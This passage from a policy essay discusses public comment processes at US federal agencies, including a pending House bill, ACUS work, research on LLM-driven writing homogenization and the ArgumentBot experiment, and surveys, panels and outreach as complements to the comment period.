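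The committee approved H.R. 9643 on July 22 by 24 votes to 19. Only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Three of those Democrats, Eleanor Holmes Norton, Stephen Lynch and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had supported the 2024 bill. Higgins said the new text already addressed the minority's concerns, and Legis1's account does not give the Democrats' reasons for opposing it. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill as of early December 2026, and the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

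On October 26, 2026, ACUS also returned to the subject by asking the public how agencies process comments. Marcum and Paine hoped their figures on docket sizes would inform this request. Responses are due by December 28, according to *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*, a digest of federal notices. Notice & Comment reports that the project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyze and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. The full membership will not consider the resulting recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will rely on the 2021 advice for at least another year.

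### Assistants that ask before they write

AI companies could address homogenization, for example by adapting each assistant to its user's own writing. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) studied this idea mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*.

One model represents each person's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often they use certain words or sentence patterns. Each writer has a preferred style, and repeated use of an assistant pulls them toward the assistant's style with strength λ, between 0 and 1. If everyone uses the same assistant, the gap between any two writers' styles eventually shrinks to 1 − λ times the gap between their preferred styles. Retraining the assistant on what its users write changes the style they move toward, but not the size of the remaining gaps.

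A personalized assistant also learns from its own user. If ρ is the share of its new training material that comes from that user, with the rest coming from everyone, the fraction of the original gap that remains is:

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.5, a shared assistant halves the differences between writers. If two thirds of the new material comes from the user, 75% of the differences remain, and if all of it does, they remain in full. In simulations with 100 writers, full personalization produced about three times as much variety as no personalization (0.171 versus 0.057 on the researchers' scale).

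The researchers also model why people would accept a shared style. In their model, each writer gains from clear, conventional prose but ignores what others lose when everyone sounds alike. As long as other people value distinctiveness, anyone who conforms at all conforms more than is best for the group. Public comments fit this model quite well, since a polished letter helps its sender but many similar letters make the agency's work harder. However, the model treats any loss of difference as harmful, while in a docket an unusual letter may be easier to notice when the others are alike.

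Personalization could therefore reduce wrong merges of strangers' letters, because the letters would share less wording. The theory has not been tested on real writers, and it covers style rather than arguments. A letter in the resident's own voice about accident risk and firefighter training would still leave out the crossing. Organizers could also use the technology to give each campaign letter a different voice, so agencies would miss more duplicates.

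Another experiment, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), tested ArgumentBot, which joins an online chat and raises arguments that nobody has mentioned. The researchers surveyed 66 experts on the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject for ten minutes. At three points, a language model compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted a message asking whether the group had considered it.

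The researchers ran two randomized experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. In the first, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups averaged 17.4 when the bot was labeled a moderator, 16.6 when it was labeled an AI moderator, and 15.4 without it. The difference between the two labels was not significant. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, it had a clear effect on the number of arguments per person in the first experiment but not in the second.

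The bot did not make people contribute more equally. In the second experiment, participants rated the discussion as less representative in most groups with the bot, and felt they had less opportunity to take part. A prompt that broadens a conversation can apparently also make people feel that someone else is steering it.

An agency should not copy ArgumentBot directly. If an assistant offered every commenter points from the same list, their letters would become more alike, and officials could read the list themselves. Rail safety experts would also be unlikely to put one town's crossing on the list. The useful part of ArgumentBot's design is the question it asks partway through. Before drafting, an assistant could ask the resident how she knows the line, what she has seen there and when, and then build the letter around her answers. Where she has no answer, it should leave a gap instead of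 inventing one.

Companies could have their general assistants do this whenever someone asks for a public comment, or an agency could offer its own assistant on the comment form. An agency's assistant would reach people who don't use chatbots, but commenters might reasonably distrust help from the agency whose proposal they oppose. Publishing the assistant's instructions and having an outside group run it would reduce that concern. People should also be able to write without it.

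A small experiment could test this idea. Researchers could ask people who live near a real project to write comments, giving half of them an ordinary AI assistant and half one that asks for facts first, and count how many comments contain a local fact that officials could check. If the share were 40% with the ordinary assistant and 60% with the other, a study with about 95 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also record how many of the facts are true, since a persistent assistant might push people to guess.

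### Surveys, panels and outreach

Agencies can also seek views from people who would never look at a docket. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Conference of the United States*, a page that collects essays on ACUS's work, includes one arguing that other kinds of outreach can produce useful feedback and reduce the pressure on notice and comment. Another argues that agencies should discourage mass comments, a position that both bills expressly reject. An agency can do more outreach without discouraging mass comments.

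A survey of randomly selected people can measure how common an opinion is among everyone a rule affects, which a docket can't. If 1,000 people answer, the margin of error is about three percentage points, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't. No such margin can be calculated for docket comments, because commenters decide for themselves whether to write. Respondents might use chatbots to answer an online survey, but a telephone or in-person survey makes that harder.

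Surveys are poor at finding rare facts. If one person in 6,000 knows about a flooded crossing, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 15% chance of including someone who does. Even then, the questionnaire needs a place for that person to mention it.

A randomly selected panel takes longer and involves fewer people. For the gas trains, the agency might invite 50 residents to spend two weekends hearing from the railroad, fire chiefs and opponents before discussing whether the risk is acceptable. Their conclusions would show what ordinary people think after they have had time to learn, which is closer to the informed preferences that Farina and colleagues wanted agencies to value. Panels are therefore most useful for value judgments, which neither technical comments nor a count of letters can settle. But a panel this small would almost certainly miss the crossing, and people who can't spare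 two weekends may decline unless the agency pays them and covers childcare.

Outreach to particular groups is the best of these methods for finding local facts. An agency that calls the school, the bus company and the volunteer fire department along the line is likely to hear about the flood without waiting for someone to mention it in a comment. Outreach can also include people who rarely comment. ACUS (2024) describes a forum it held with officials, community advocates and scholars on bringing underserved communities into regulatory policymaking. But officials choose whom to call, so they may miss people they don't know about or favor groups that agree with them. They should record whom they contacted and put a summary of each conversation in the docket, where others can correct it.

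Surveys and panels can't replace the comment period. The APA gives every interested person the right to submit a written comment, and an agency can't satisfy that right by consulting 50 or 1,000 people it chose. A federal survey will usually need OMB's approval, which can take months, and a panel that gives the agency collective advice may need a charter and open meetings under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. An agency that relies on a survey or panel should publish the results in time for people to comment on them. Even if the panel and a majority of those surveyed support the rule, the agency would still have to answer a resident who writes that fire crews can't reach the tracks in spring.
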